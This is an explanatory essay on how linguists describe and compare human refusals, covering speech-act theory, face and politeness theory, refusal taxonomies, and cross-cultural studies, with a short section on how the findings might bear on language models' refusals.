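# What the Linguistics of Human Refusals Can Teach About Designing AI Refusals

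## What a refusal is and how linguists describe it

A refusal is a response that declines a request, either openly ("I can't") or by implication ("I have plans tonight"). Refusals are a standard topic in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Mostly since the 1980s, researchers in this field have collected refusals from speakers of many languages, sorted them into types and tried to explain why people so rarely just say no. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also refuse requests, and the companies that train them have to decide how those refusals should sound. The research on people is an obvious place to look for guidance, but it is less clear how much of it applies to models, because people and models refuse for different reasons and in different circumstances.

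### Refusing as a speech act

A speech act is something a person does by saying something. The British philosopher J. L. Austin gave the idea its modern form in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Someone who says "I resign" is resigning, not describing a resignation. Austin distinguished between uttering words with a certain meaning (the locutionary act), what the speaker does in uttering them (the illocutionary act), and the effect on the listener (the perlocutionary act). Suppose someone replies "I have class" to an invitation to coffee. The words state a fact about a timetable, but the speaker uses them to refuse, and the effect might be disappointment or a second invitation for another day. No word in the reply means "no", so the listener has to infer the refusal. Linguists call this an indirect speech act.

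*I'm Sorry-Can I Think About It?* (Felix-Brasdefer and Bardovi-Harlig, 2010), a chapter for language teachers, classes refusals as responding acts because they follow someone else's request, offer, invitation or suggestion. Refusals are hard to plan because the refuser doesn't choose the moment or the subject and usually has only a second or two to find the words. They are also hard to avoid. A person who feels awkward about making a request can keep quiet, but listeners interpret almost any reply in terms of the turn before it. Someone who hears "Could you lend me fifty pounds?" and changes the subject has already given a kind of answer.

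A refusal usually takes more than one turn. The requester may ask why, scale the request down or propose another date, and each calls for a further response. Some of the moves that Felix-Brasdefer and Bardovi-Harlig list seem suited to such an exchange. "Can I think about it?" postpones the answer, and "Can you tell me more about the class?" gives the next turn back to the requester. Salazar Campillo, Safont-Jordà and Codina-Espurz (2009) add in *Refusal Strategies* that lengthy negotiation makes refusing challenging even in one's first language, and more so in a second.

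### Face

The usual explanation for all this effort is face. Goffman brought the idea into sociology in a 1955 essay, reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967), which cited earlier writing on the Chinese concept. In any encounter, a person acts out what Goffman called a line, a pattern of words and behaviour that expresses a view of the situation and the people in it. Face is the positive social value that the person claims through that line. Goffman described it as "only on loan to him from society" because it depends on other people going along with the claim.

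Self-respect therefore requires people to guard their own face, and considerateness requires them to protect the faces of others. Goffman's example of street salesmen shows how hard considerateness can make it to refuse. The salesmen know that if they adopt a manner that will look foolish unless the customer buys, a reluctant customer may buy just to spare them the embarrassment. Goffman also passes on a senior British civil servant's cynical advice that a junior clerk's feelings need no regard when the public interest requires his removal, while those of a Permanent Secretary are "a principal element in the situation".

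Brown and Levinson built a linguistic theory on this foundation in *Politeness* (1987), the core of which they had published in 1978. They divided face into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish to act unimpeded. Some utterances by their nature threaten one or the other, and Brown and Levinson called these face-threatening acts. In their theory, politeness is what speakers do to reduce the threat.

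Scholars do not agree on which face a refusal threatens. Haugh (2006), in *Emic Perspectives on the Positive-Negative Politeness Distinction*, gives a refusal as the example of a threat to positive face. Salazar Campillo and colleagues say it threatens the requester's negative face, the wish to keep one's future choices open. Both readings seem right. A person who asks a friend for a lift to the airport and hears "no" learns that the friend does not share the wish, which threatens positive face, and still has no lift, which threatens negative face. The refuser also risks looking unkind and having less claim on help later.

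Brown and Levinson set out five ways of handling a face-threatening act, running from the least cautious to the most. Applied to refusals, they look like this:

- Refuse baldly: "No."
- Refuse with positive politeness, which stresses approval or friendship: "You know I love working with you, but not tonight."
- Refuse with negative politeness, which shows deference and regret: "I'm terribly sorry, I'm afraid I won't be able to."
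- Refuse off the record, so that the hearer has to infer it: "It's my daughter's birthday."
- Do not perform the act at all.

The last option works badly for refusals. A tactful person can keep a criticism to themselves, but a person who doesn't refuse a request must either agree, as Goffman's reluctant customer does by ending up buying, or stay silent, which sounds like a refusal anyway.

### The weight of a face threat

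How much caution does a given act need? Brown and Levinson proposed a sum:

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

W is the weight of the face-threatening act. D is the social distance between speaker (S) and hearer (H), P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is the rank of the imposition, or how serious people in that culture consider such an act. The greater the weight, the further down the list of strategies a speaker should go.

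Suppose someone asks an office worker to stay until 9 p.m. to help finish a report, and the worker wants to refuse. In the refusal, the worker is the speaker and the person who asked is the hearer. Each factor has a value from 1 to 5, invented for this example.

| Who refuses whom | Distance | Hearer's power | Imposition | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker refuses a friend in the office | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
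| Worker refuses the boss | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Boss refuses the same request from the worker | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The hours and the report are the same each time, but refusing the boss weighs twice as much as refusing the friend. The friend may get "Can't tonight, sorry", while the boss gets regrets and a reason. The last row shows why the order of the letters in P(H, S) matters. Unlike distance, power depends on who is speaking to whom, so the boss can be blunter with the worker than the worker can with the boss.

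The linguists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu found a similar asymmetry among airline crews. When they asked captains and first officers how they would get the other to change course around a thunderstorm, captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted. They were not studying refusals, but their finding fits the power term in the formula. It is also a reminder that mitigation is a drawback when the hearer needs to understand at once.

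Imposition is the hardest of the three terms to apply to a refusal. Truman State University's teaching page *Power & Solidarity* explains it with loans. Asking to borrow someone's book for a week takes more politeness than asking for their pen for a minute, and asking for their car takes a lot more than either. For the person refusing, the order may well be reversed. Few people take offence when a colleague will not lend a car, but most would expect a reason if the colleague would not lend a pen. R then has to stand for how seriously the people involved take the refusal, not the size of the favour. None of the three quantities has a natural unit, so the sum is best treated as a way to rank situations, not as a measurement.

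### The objection from outside the West

Brown and Levinson meant their theory to hold for all languages, and this is the claim critics have challenged most strongly. They argue that negative face, the concern for personal territory and freedom from interference, generalises a Western, individualistic idea of the self. According to Haugh, Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Japanese speakers care most about their position in the group and acceptance by its other members. Sachiko Ide made a related argument. Pizziconi, who re-examined both, describes them as holding that politeness depends more on what suits the situation than on the speaker's own motives.

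Much of the dispute is about honorifics, the respectful forms that Japanese speakers use according to whom they are addressing. Speakers use them even when they aren't asking for anything or criticising anyone. This is hard to explain if politeness exists to soften threats, because these sentences don't seem to contain any.

Defenders of the theory answer with its formula. They argue that even when there is no imposition, a large difference in power or a large social distance still makes the total high, and a high total calls for politeness. Haugh describes this argument, which appears in work by Usami and by Fukuda and Asato. *A study of linguistic politeness in Japanese* reaches a compatible conclusion from the dialogue of television dramas. It allows for many influences on politeness, including social norms, but maintains that the theory of face applies to Japanese and forms the base of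 politeness in the language.

Haugh was not persuaded. If a superior asks what day it is and a junior colleague replies, "Today is Saturday," the formula gives the reply some weight because the superior has power. But the reply plainly threatens neither the superior's wish for approval nor the superior's freedom to act. Haugh argues that the defenders have kept the word "face" but given up the division into positive and negative face that made the theory distinctive. Building on work by Robert Arundale, Haugh suggests replacing that division with a more abstract tension between connectedness and separateness, which takes a different form in each culture. In American English the two sides would be mutual approval and personal autonomy, and in Chinese, sincerity and restraint.

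For the study of refusals, this dispute weakens the formula less than it weakens the universal claim. The Saturday example is damaging because the sentence threatens nobody, but a refusal disappoints someone whichever theory is right. A criticism by Locher and Watts (2005) also leaves the formula useful for refusals. They praise the theory's thoroughness but argue that it is really a theory of facework, concerned only with softening face-threatening acts. This is a serious limit on a theory of politeness but hardly matters for the study of refusals.

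A polite refusal in one culture may not be recognized as a refusal in another. Haugh watched an Australian guest, speaking Chinese, decline tea and biscuits with thanks because he was not hungry. The host put biscuits on his plate anyway. She had apparently taken his answer as a show of restraint, and she insisted to show that the offer was sincere. He could not have predicted this by accounting for distance, power or imposition. Research has since moved towards cases like this one. *Politeness and impoliteness* (Brown, 2017) describes a shift over forty years from studying linguistic forms to studying how people negotiate politeness as they interact.

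### The parts of a refusal

Face theory explains why people soften refusals, but to describe how they do it, researchers needed a list of the parts of a refusal. Keiko Ueda counted sixteen ways to avoid saying no in Japanese in 1972, and Joan Rubin proposed nine ways of refusing across several cultures in 1983. Most later studies adopted the list that Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published in 1990 in a study of how Japanese learners of English refuse. The three researchers used a discourse completion test, a questionnaire that describes a situation and asks people to write what they would say.

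Their taxonomy divides the parts of a refusal into semantic formulas and adjuncts. Semantic formulas, which are either direct or indirect, can serve as a refusal on their own. Adjuncts accompany a refusal but cannot serve as one by themselves. The table below follows the version in *Refusals*, a page for language teachers from the University of Minnesota's Center for Advanced Research on Language Acquisition (CARLA), with each part rewritten as an answer to the request to stay until nine.

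| Group | Part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Performative verb | "I refuse." |
| Direct | Plain "no", or a statement of unwillingness or inability | "No." "I won't." "I can't." |
| Indirect | Regret | "I'm sorry." |
| Indirect | Wish | "I wish I could." |
| Indirect | Reason | "My children are home alone." |
| Indirect | Alternative | "Why don't you ask Sam?" |
| Indirect | Condition for acceptance | "If you'd told me this morning, I would have." |
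| Indirect | Promise of future acceptance | "Next time I will." |
| Indirect | Principle | "I never work evenings." |
| Indirect | Philosophy | "Tired people make mistakes." |
| Indirect | Attempt to dissuade | "I'd be no use to you by seven." |
| Indirect | Acceptance that works as a refusal | "Well, maybe, we'll see." |
| Indirect | Avoidance | Silence, a joke, or "Until nine?" |
| Adjunct | Positive opinion or feeling | "I'd love to help." |
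| Adjunct | Empathy | "I know you're under pressure." |
| Adjunct | Pause filler | "Uh", "well" |
| Adjunct | Gratitude | "Thanks for thinking of me." |

Some categories in this taxonomy cover very different responses. Attempts to dissuade, for example, include letting the other person off the hook ("Don't worry about it") as well as guilt trips, threats and attacks such as "Who do you think you are?" Moralising refusals, which present the request or the person making it as wrong, fall under the same heading as some quite gentle responses.

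The function of one part of a refusal can also depend on the other parts. "I'm sorry", alone after a request, is an indirect refusal. In "I'm sorry, I can't", the direct refusal is "I can't", and Felix-Brasdefer and Bardovi-Harlig treat the apology in such cases as a modification of it. Researchers who count direct and indirect refusals have to decide how to classify these combinations, and totals from different studies may differ for that reason alone.

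The taxonomy also reflects how the data were collected. A written questionnaire captures one turn and no body language. Salazar Campillo and colleagues recount that when Susan Gass and Noël Houck videotaped role plays instead, they had to extend the taxonomy with responses such as requests for clarification. Researchers have since adapted it to other settings, and recently to language models.

Salazar Campillo and colleagues review a study that suggests which parts of a refusal people use most. William Turnbull and Karen Saxton (1997) analysed 70 refusals from telephone calls to university students who had earlier agreed to take part in a psychological study. That study involved reactions to electric shock, so the researchers expected refusals. In 44 per cent of cases the students said they were unable to take part ("I can't"), and in 33 per cent they named an obstacle ("I have to work").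 Only 7 per cent said that they did not want to, though probably many more were unwilling to receive electric shocks. "I can't" often seems to be a polite way of saying "I won't", and it protects both sides because being unable to do something implies no judgement of the request or of the person who made it.

### An employee declines overtime

The CARLA page analyzes a short scene in which a boss asks an employee to stay until about nine. Because a request threatens the hearer's negative face, the boss softens it by opening with "I was wondering if you might be able to". The employee's answer has a preparation, a core that linguists call the head act, and a follow-up. The table follows CARLA's analysis for the place of each part and uses the taxonomy for the labels.

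| Words | Place in the sequence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Uh" | Before the refusal | Adjunct: pause filler |
| "I'd really like to" | Before the refusal | Adjunct: positive feeling |
| "but I can't" | Head act | Direct refusal: inability |
| "I'm sorry" | After the refusal | Indirect: regret |
| "I have plans" | After the refusal | Indirect: reason |
| "I really can't stay" | After the refusal | Direct refusal: inability, repeated |

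Removing parts of the answer shows what each contributes. Without the two direct refusals, the boss would still understand from the regret and the plans that the answer is no. Without those as well, only "Uh, I'd really like to" would remain, which sounds like the start of a yes. This illustrates the rule that adjuncts cannot refuse alone. If the employee gave only the head act, the boss would know just as much about who will be in the office at nine, but would hear no sign that the employee minds letting anyone down.

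### Dispreferred responses

Conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, explains the order of the parts. Many turns come in pairs, such as a request and its answer. The preferred response is the one that the first turn was designed to obtain, so a refusal is a dispreferred response to a request. "Preferred" describes the structure of the talk, not anyone's private wishes, so an employee who is delighted to have an excuse will still hesitate before giving it. Which response is preferred depends on the first turn. After "I look terrible today", for example, the preferred response is to disagree.

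According to CARLA, acceptances tend to be direct and to come without much delay or explanation, while refusals tend to come late, with mitigation and reasons. The delay suggests that the refuser has a good reason and would have agreed if possible. It also warns the requester, who can then withdraw or shrink the request before anyone has said no. The employee's "uh" does both. Salazar Campillo and colleagues connect this pattern with face, noting that for Brown and Levinson, a response is often dispreferred because of concern for face. A fast, bare "no" is a refusal delivered like an acceptance, which may be why it can sound hostile when the speaker meant only to be brief.

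### When the refuser is a language model

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it further towards the answers they want, some of which are refusals. Many of these refusals reflect the provider's rules, for instance on weapons or on other people's private data. Others report an inability, as when a user asks about a file that the model cannot open. Three differences make the comparison with people uncertain. First, a model has no face of its own to lose in the ordinary sense, so Goffman's rule of self-respect doesn't clearly apply to it, although the user can lose face as easily as ever. Second, its users are strangers whose motives it cannot check, whereas the employee in the overtime example knows the boss and has a fair idea why the boss is asking. Third, it answers millions of people, so a phrase that insults one user in a thousand insults thousands,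 and a weakness in the wording that one user learns to exploit can be exploited by all the others.

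## How people refuse in different languages

Linguists who compare refusals across languages have mostly used questionnaires, because these let them present the same situation to people in two countries and count the answers. Some researchers ask people to act out a conversation instead, and a few record daily life and wait for refusals to happen. Each method misses something that the others capture, so how to interpret a claim such as "Japanese speakers refuse indirectly" depends on how the refusals were collected.

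### Japanese and American answers to a questionnaire

The best-known comparison is between Japanese and American English. Takahashi and Beebe (1987), in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, gave a discourse completion test to 80 people: 20 Japanese speakers writing in Japanese, 20 Americans writing in English, and 40 Japanese learners of English, half of them in Japan and half in the United States. The test's twelve situations covered requests, invitations, offers and suggestions, each made once by someone of higher status than the respondent, once by an equal and once by someone of lower status. For example, respondents had to turn down a worker who wanted a raise and a cleaning woman who offered to pay for a vase she had broken. The test never used the word "refusal", but only a refusal would fit the blank.

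Takahashi and Beebe split each answer into the parts named in the taxonomy and noted their order. They generally kept only parts that at least 40 per cent of a group had used.

| Situation | Japanese speakers, in Japanese | Americans, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Boss's invitation to a party | Positive opinion or apology, then reason, then avoidance or apology | Positive opinion or gratitude, then regret, then reason |
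| Friend's invitation to dinner | Apology or an adjunct, then reason | Positive opinion, then regret, then reason, then gratitude |
| Cleaning woman's offer to pay | Letting her off the hook, then philosophy, then letting her off again | Letting her off the hook, then explanation |

The philosophy was a remark such as "Things with shapes eventually break." Americans told the cleaning woman once not to worry and said nothing more. When refusing invitations, they usually said something warm before saying they were sorry, and Takahashi and Beebe note that a refusal that starts with regret sounds slightly abrupt to an American. But the order may depend on the situation as much as on the culture. CARLA's *American English Refusals* lists the same warm opening for refusing requests, especially from people of higher or lower status. When an equal makes the request, according to the page, Americans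 generally express regret and then give a reason, much as the Japanese speakers did with the friend's invitation.

The next table shows how many times the average person used some of these parts across the twelve situations.

| Part | Japanese speakers | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Reason | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Avoidance | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Attempt to dissuade | 3.2 | 1.8 |
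| Positive opinion | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Gratitude | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Empathy | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Pause filler | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The two groups gave almost the same number of reasons. Americans used about twice as many direct refusals as Japanese speakers, who used nearly three times as much avoidance. Takahashi and Beebe had only 20 people in each group and report no significance tests, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The gap in pause fillers may reflect how people write more than how they speak, since not everyone who hesitates aloud would think to write "um".

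Totals like these also don't show the effect of status. Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz examined this in their 1990 study, the source of the taxonomy. As Takahashi and Beebe summarise it, Japanese speakers, in both Japanese and English, expressed regret more often than Americans when they refused someone of higher status, and less often when they refused someone of lower status. Their reasons were also often vaguer, closer to "I'm busy" than to "I have three final exams tomorrow". In Brown and Levinson's formula, the same boss seems to have a higher value for power in Japan than in the United States.

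### Spanish, Arabic and Korean

Results like these can lead people to sort cultures into direct and indirect ones, and some later work seems to fit that division. Pedrosa García (2024), in *Refusals in Japanese and Spanish*, gave the questionnaire from the 1990 study to 18 Spaniards, 18 Japanese speakers and 18 Japanese students with advanced Spanish. Direct refusals made up 24 per cent of the parts the Spaniards used, 9 per cent of those the Japanese speakers used in Japanese, and 21 per cent of those the students used in Spanish. The Japanese speakers relied more on reasons (29 per cent, against 17 for the Spaniards) and on regret (14 per cent, against 7). One Spaniard complained about long unpaid hours and threatened that the staff would leave unless they got three days off.

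These percentages are shares of the parts that make up refusals, not of whole refusals, which affects how direct a group appears. "Sorry, I can't" is 50 per cent direct because one of its two parts is direct. The employee in CARLA's overtime scene clearly refuses, saying "I can't" and "I really can't stay", but scores only 33 per cent because the refusal also has four softer parts. A low score may therefore mean that people avoid saying no, or that they say no and add softer parts.

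Pedrosa García also split the results by status. The table gives direct refusals as a percentage of all parts.

| Person refused | Spaniards | Japanese students, in Spanish | Japanese speakers, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 31 | 23 | 12 |
| Lower status | 24 | 22 | 8 |
| Higher status | 18 | 18 | 6 |

All three groups were most direct with equals, who in this questionnaire are mostly friends, and least direct with superiors, as Brown and Levinson's formula predicts. The share of direct refusals falls by a little over 40 per cent between equals and superiors for both the Spaniards and the Japanese speakers, though from different starting levels. These figures therefore give little support to Pedrosa García's conclusion that the Spaniards were less sensitive to status.

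Arabic speakers in Jordan refused a boss more directly than a neighbour or a friend. In *Proficiency effects on L2 Arabic refusals*, Al Masaeed, Taguchi and Tamimi asked 15 university students to refuse aloud in three imagined situations. Direct refusals made up 26 per cent of the parts of their refusals to a boss who wanted them to work late, compared with 15 per cent for a neighbour who wanted to borrow their car and 14 per cent for a friend who wanted to borrow money. Neither the stereotype of a deferential, indirect culture nor the politeness formula would predict this. Al Masaeed and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to end the matter quickly, before the boss could negotiate. That would also explain why they gave the boss vague reasons that are hard to argue with, such as "I have other commitments". They gave the neighbour, whom people in Jordan are expected to treat with great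 respect, a specific reason and often an alternative, such as an offer to call a taxi.

The numbers are small (ten direct refusals to the boss, six to the neighbour and four to the friend), and other studies of Arabic disagree with each other. According to Al Masaeed and colleagues, a 2002 study by Nelson and others found that Arabic speakers are more direct with equals, while a 2003 study by Al-Issa found that they tend to be briefer and less indirect with superiors. Nelson and colleagues studied Egyptian Arabic, so the difference may come from the country, the choice of situations, or both.

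Refusal styles also vary among Korean speakers. In *A comparative study of Korean and Chinese learners' strategy use*, Xu and Wu (2026) review research in which only about 7 per cent of Koreans refused directly, as well as a study of North Korean refugees living in the South, who preferred direct refusals to indirect ones. Another study in their review, *The use of refusal strategies in interlanguage speech act performance* (2020), compared how Korean and Norwegian students refused in English. The two groups differed slightly in how often they used direct and indirect refusals, and did not differ significantly in their use of adjuncts.

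### What a questionnaire can record

Questionnaires record what people think they would say. Al Masaeed and colleagues acknowledge this about their own spoken questionnaire, which they chose to measure what learners know about refusing, not how they perform in a conversation. The method works well for that purpose because it holds the situation constant across languages and shows which forms people regard as proper.

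A normal questionnaire captures only one turn, so respondents never have to refuse a second time, and it doesn't record a two-second silence. Respondents also have to refuse, even though many of them might have agreed to the boss's request in real life. People who would have agreed may refuse differently from people who really mean to say no. Some situations are also unfamiliar. When Xu and Wu tried out their first questionnaire, some participants said they would hardly ever meet certain scenarios in real life, so Xu and Wu rewrote it.

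People may also be more polite than usual when a researcher asks them to imagine a scene. Xu and Wu cite a comparison of Chinese and Korean requests in which speakers of both languages were more direct in natural conversation than in role plays. If the same holds for refusals, studies of imagined situations overstate how polite people are.

### Role plays and longer exchanges

In a role play, two people act out a situation and the researcher records the whole exchange. In *Dispreferred Responses in Interlanguage Pragmatics*, Félix-Brasdefer (2009) had 15 American men with advanced Spanish refuse a professor's advice to take an extra class, a boss's request to work late and a boss's invitation to a farewell party. A Mexican lecturer in the students' own department played the professor and the boss, so the difference in rank was partly real. When a student refused, the lecturer usually insisted,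 as people in many parts of Latin America expect after a refusal. The student then had to refuse again without seeming rude or open to persuasion.

The refusals in the 45 conversations contained 434 parts. Of these, 20 per cent were reasons, 16 per cent were partial agreement ("Yes, but...") and just under 10 per cent were direct refusals. Refusing the invitation took the most parts, 160, because the boss kept trying to persuade the speaker. A questionnaire with one blank would have captured only the opening of these refusals.

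Félix-Brasdefer had already used the same three kinds of situation to compare two groups of native Spanish speakers. Mexicans from Tlaxcala delayed their refusals with prefaces and hedges, while Dominicans from Santiago barely delayed theirs and kept the exchange shorter. Describing Spanish speakers as direct may therefore fit the Spaniards in Pedrosa García's sample but not the Mexicans.

In *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, Ebsworth and Kodama (2011) recorded eight pairs of American women and eight pairs of Japanese women acting out a refused request, and interviewed them afterwards. All the pairs needed several turns to reach a successful outcome. The Americans often proposed another plan and emphasised honesty, while the Japanese speakers often left the refusal implied and spoke in more broken utterances. This agrees with the questionnaires on Japanese indirectness.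 The interviews also suggest that some Americans may value an open refusal because it is honest.

Americans also soften their refusals a good deal. In *The Pragmatics of Refusing a Request in Italian and American English*, Verzella and Tommaso (2020) used guided conversations and found that Americans did this with praise and encouragement, which appeal to positive face, while Italians combined apologies with long explanations, which appeal to negative face. The two groups were protecting different kinds of face, so neither comes out as more polite.

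Xu and Wu used a questionnaire to collect whole exchanges of request and refusal. They wrote 24 scenarios, three for each combination of equal or unequal status, a close or distant relationship, and an easy or difficult refusal. The participants were 43 Koreans and 151 Chinese learners of Korean, of whom 67 were advanced and 84 intermediate. The learners gave reasons more often than the Koreans did and used avoidance, such as changing the subject, less often. The gap in reasons was smaller for the advanced learners than for the intermediate ones, but the gap in avoidance was about the same for both. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they refused directly. Because nobody answered in Chinese, the study cannot show whether the learners brought these habits from their first language or whether all learners of Korean share them.

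Status alone had no significant effect on any type of refusal in this study, although with three scenarios per combination it could easily have missed a modest one. Status did matter in combination with other factors. For instance, participants relied most on reasons when refusing someone of unequal status whom they did not know well. Closeness had a clearer effect. People used more parts to refuse someone close to them than someone distant, which is hard to reconcile with a formula in which distance adds weight. This may be because friends press harder. Apologies, thanks and other expressions of feeling fit the formula better, since they were more common with people who were not close.

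### Recordings of everyday requests

*Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence of what people do when nobody has asked them to refuse. It uses 41 hours of video of 363 people cooking, eating, working and talking, mostly at home or around the village. The videos cover eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Cha'palaa (Ecuador), Siwu (Ghana) and Murrinhpatha (northern Australia). The researchers looked for every moment when one adult signalled a need for immediate help, such as by asking for a knife or visibly struggling to reach a light switch. They found 1,100, or about one every 2.3 minutes.

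People usually helped when asked. In the 950 cases that ended in help, a refusal or no response, they helped 752 times, refused 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. On average across the languages, helping was seven times as common as refusing. Whether the people involved were relatives made no significant difference.

Of the 90 refusals, 67 (74 per cent) included a reason. In 57 of these the reason was the whole refusal, as in "I'm busy" or "There's too little left", and in the other ten it came with a "no". Another six refusals consisted of "no" alone, so the word appeared in only 16 of the 90. The remaining 17 took other forms. One Italian speaker replied, "Get your own knife!", a Polish speaker asked why the light needed to be on, and a Cha'palaa speaker pulled both hands away from the object in question.

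Almost all refusals involved speech, while most people who helped did so silently and hardly ever explained why they were helping. English and Italian speakers were more likely than speakers of other languages to say something as they helped, perhaps because they often phrase requests as questions ("Can you bring me a knife?"), which invite an answer such as "sure".

Rossi and colleagues found no significant effect of language on whether people gave a reason for refusing. The test was weak because each language had few refusals, from six in Murrinhpatha to nineteen in Polish. Still, people gave reasons in more than 60 per cent of refusals in every language. Earlier work by members of the team links unexplained refusals with friction between the two people, so giving a reason probably serves a social purpose.

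The study's main limit is that it covers only requests between people on familiar terms, mostly for favours that took seconds. The team left out interactions with an institutional purpose, such as buying food in a canteen, and suggests studying strangers and formal settings next, which are closer to the conditions in which a language model refuses. Setting also affects how speakers of the same language refuse. The Italians who apologised at length to Verzella and Tommaso were taking part in a guided conversation, while the one who said "Get your own knife!" was among people they knew.

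### What is shared and what varies

Researchers find reasons in refusals whichever method they use. Reasons were the most common part of refusals in both the Japanese and American questionnaires and in the Spanish role plays, and they appeared in about three quarters of the refusals on video. The video study also compared people who refused with people who said yes, which is not possible with the imagined refusals. The comparison supports the conversation analysts' view that refusing takes more explanation than agreeing, across languages whose speakers have had little contact with one another. The study's eight languages are a small sample of the world's several thousand, but they come from five continents and from both small rural communities and industrial societies.

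What counts as a good reason varies more. Jordanian students gave vague reasons to their boss and specific ones to their neighbour. The Japanese respondents in Pedrosa García's study favoured family commitments, and Takahashi and Beebe found Japanese reasons less specific than American ones. So the finding that people everywhere explain their refusals doesn't show how much they should explain.

The order of the parts varies too, though not always for reasons of politeness. Xu and Wu describe a comparison of six Asian languages, some of which put the main word of a phrase first ("eat rice") and some last ("rice eat"). Speakers of the first type of language tended to put the refusal itself before the other parts of the reply, while speakers of the second type tended to put it after. Japanese and Korean both put the main word last, so their speakers may reach the refusal late partly out of grammatical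 habit. An English speaker could mistake this delay for reluctance.

Most of the studies find that status has some effect on how people refuse, but they disagree about its size and even its direction. The Japanese respondents apologised more to superiors, the Jordanians were blunter with them, and Xu and Wu found no clear effect of status by itself. Building a rule such as "be more indirect with superiors" on this evidence would be risky, even for a single language.

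The clearest difference in the recordings was that Murrinhpatha speakers were significantly more likely to ignore a request, with odds about three times the average for the eight languages. Joe Blythe, who recorded them, speculates that this may have developed as a way to cope with "humbug", the Aboriginal Australian term for persistent demands for goods and services. Someone who doesn't respond avoids both doing the favour and refusing it. Murrinhpatha speakers still helped far more often than they ignored a request, but an outsider who expected an answer every time could mistake their silence for an insult.

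### Pragmatic transfer

Differences like these cause trouble when people refuse in a second language. Pragmatic transfer means carrying the social conventions of one language into another. Transfer does no harm when the conventions agree, and Pedrosa García, following the linguist Gabriele Kasper, calls this positive transfer. For example, someone who always gives a reason when refusing in their first language will seldom go wrong by giving one in a second. Negative transfer happens when the conventions differ.

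One of the advanced learners whom Takahashi and Beebe studied in the United States declined the boss's party invitation with the words "I am very delighted and honored to be asked to attend the party, but". The grammar is correct, and an American would also open with something positive, but "honored" is too formal for a party invitation. An American would more likely say "I'd love to". Japanese respondents often said they felt honored when they declined a promotion in their own language, so the learner seems to have translated a normal Japanese courtesy. An American boss who did not know this might find the answer stiff or even suspect sarcasm.

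Beginners rarely make this mistake, because they lack the vocabulary. One lower-level learner answered the same invitation with "I'm very very sorry, I can't go." Takahashi and Beebe argued from such cases that transfer increases with fluency, at least until a learner comes close to a native speaker, because fluent learners have the language to express habits from their first language. Their counts only weakly support this. Among learners living in the United States, the advanced group followed the Japanese order of parts in two of the twelve situations and the weaker group in one. Among learners in Japan, the weaker group followed it slightly more often. Where learners lived seemed to matter more. The two groups in Japan followed the Japanese order nine times in total, compared with three times for the two groups in the United States.

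Later research has not settled the question. Al Masaeed and colleagues report that Nader Morkus found more negative transfer among advanced American learners of Arabic than among intermediate ones. The advanced students of Spanish in Pedrosa García's study were nearly as direct as Spaniards and showed no negative transfer, but the study had no weaker students to compare them with.

English speakers transfer their habits too. In Félix-Brasdefer's role plays, the American students used "lo siento", the textbook translation of "I'm sorry", for 21 of their 28 apologies. When native Spanish speakers refuse, they use a range of other expressions, such as "qué pena" ("what a shame"), and like "lo siento" least. One student who had spent five months in Ecuador used it three times in a single refusal.

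Learners can also misjudge refusals for reasons other than the influence of their first language. The advanced learners of Arabic in the study by Al Masaeed and colleagues said too much. They used 146 parts across the three situations, while the same number of native speakers used 104, and they listed several reasons where a Jordanian would have given one. Al Masaeed and colleagues warn that giving many reasons can sound like a lecture on why the person should never have asked. The learners' language was also too formal for refusing a neighbour. About two thirds of their words were in Modern Standard Arabic, the variety used for news and political speeches, while the native speakers answered in everyday dialect.

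Translation can go wrong in the same way. Takahashi and Beebe tell the story of the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Satō, whom President Nixon asked to limit textile exports to the United States. Satō replied "Zensho shimasu", and the interpreter translated it literally as "I'll take care of it." From a Japanese politician, the phrase is a polite refusal, but the literal translation didn't convey that, and Nixon was furious when nothing happened. Takahashi and Beebe date the exchange to 1974, two years after Satō left office, so the details are unreliable, though the misunderstanding is plausible.

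Listeners tend to forgive bad grammar more readily than a refusal in the wrong tone. They make allowances for a wrong verb ending because it shows that the speaker is still learning the language. When a refusal is fluent but its tone is wrong, they are more likely to think the speaker is rude or cold. Language models write fluently in dozens of languages, so a user who finds a model's refusal cold has even less reason to blame its command of the language.

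## How people react to being refused by other people

People in many languages apologise and give reasons when they refuse, but this does not show that doing so makes a refusal easier to take. It may do more to ease the guilt of the person refusing. To find out, researchers have to study the people being refused, whom they have studied much less often than the people refusing.

### Apologies

For *When Saying Sorry May Not Help* (2017), Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues asked people how best to say no to someone called Taylor and collected 1,096 answers. Depending on the version, Taylor wanted to join a weekly lunch group, go on a date, become friends after a party or share a home for another year. Some form of "sorry" or "apology" appeared in 39 per cent of the answers. Small teams of raters then imagined being Taylor and scored each answer on a seven-point scale for how hurt and how accepted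 they would feel. The table combines the two scores, so a higher number means more hurt.

| Taylor's request | Answers with an apology | Hurt, with apology | Hurt, without | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the lunch group | 52% | 3.92 | 3.62 | 0.47 |
| Go on a date | 29% | No significant difference | | |
| Become friends | 35% | 4.65 | 4.37 | 0.27 |
| Share a home again | 22% | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.40 |

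The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The result for the friendship request could be due to chance, but across all four requests d was 0.35, which is statistically significant and amounts to about a third of a point on the scale.

These figures do not prove that the apologies caused the extra hurt, because the writers chose whether to apologise. Those with a harsher message may have been more likely to do so. There were also very few raters, with five for the lunch group and three for each of the other requests.

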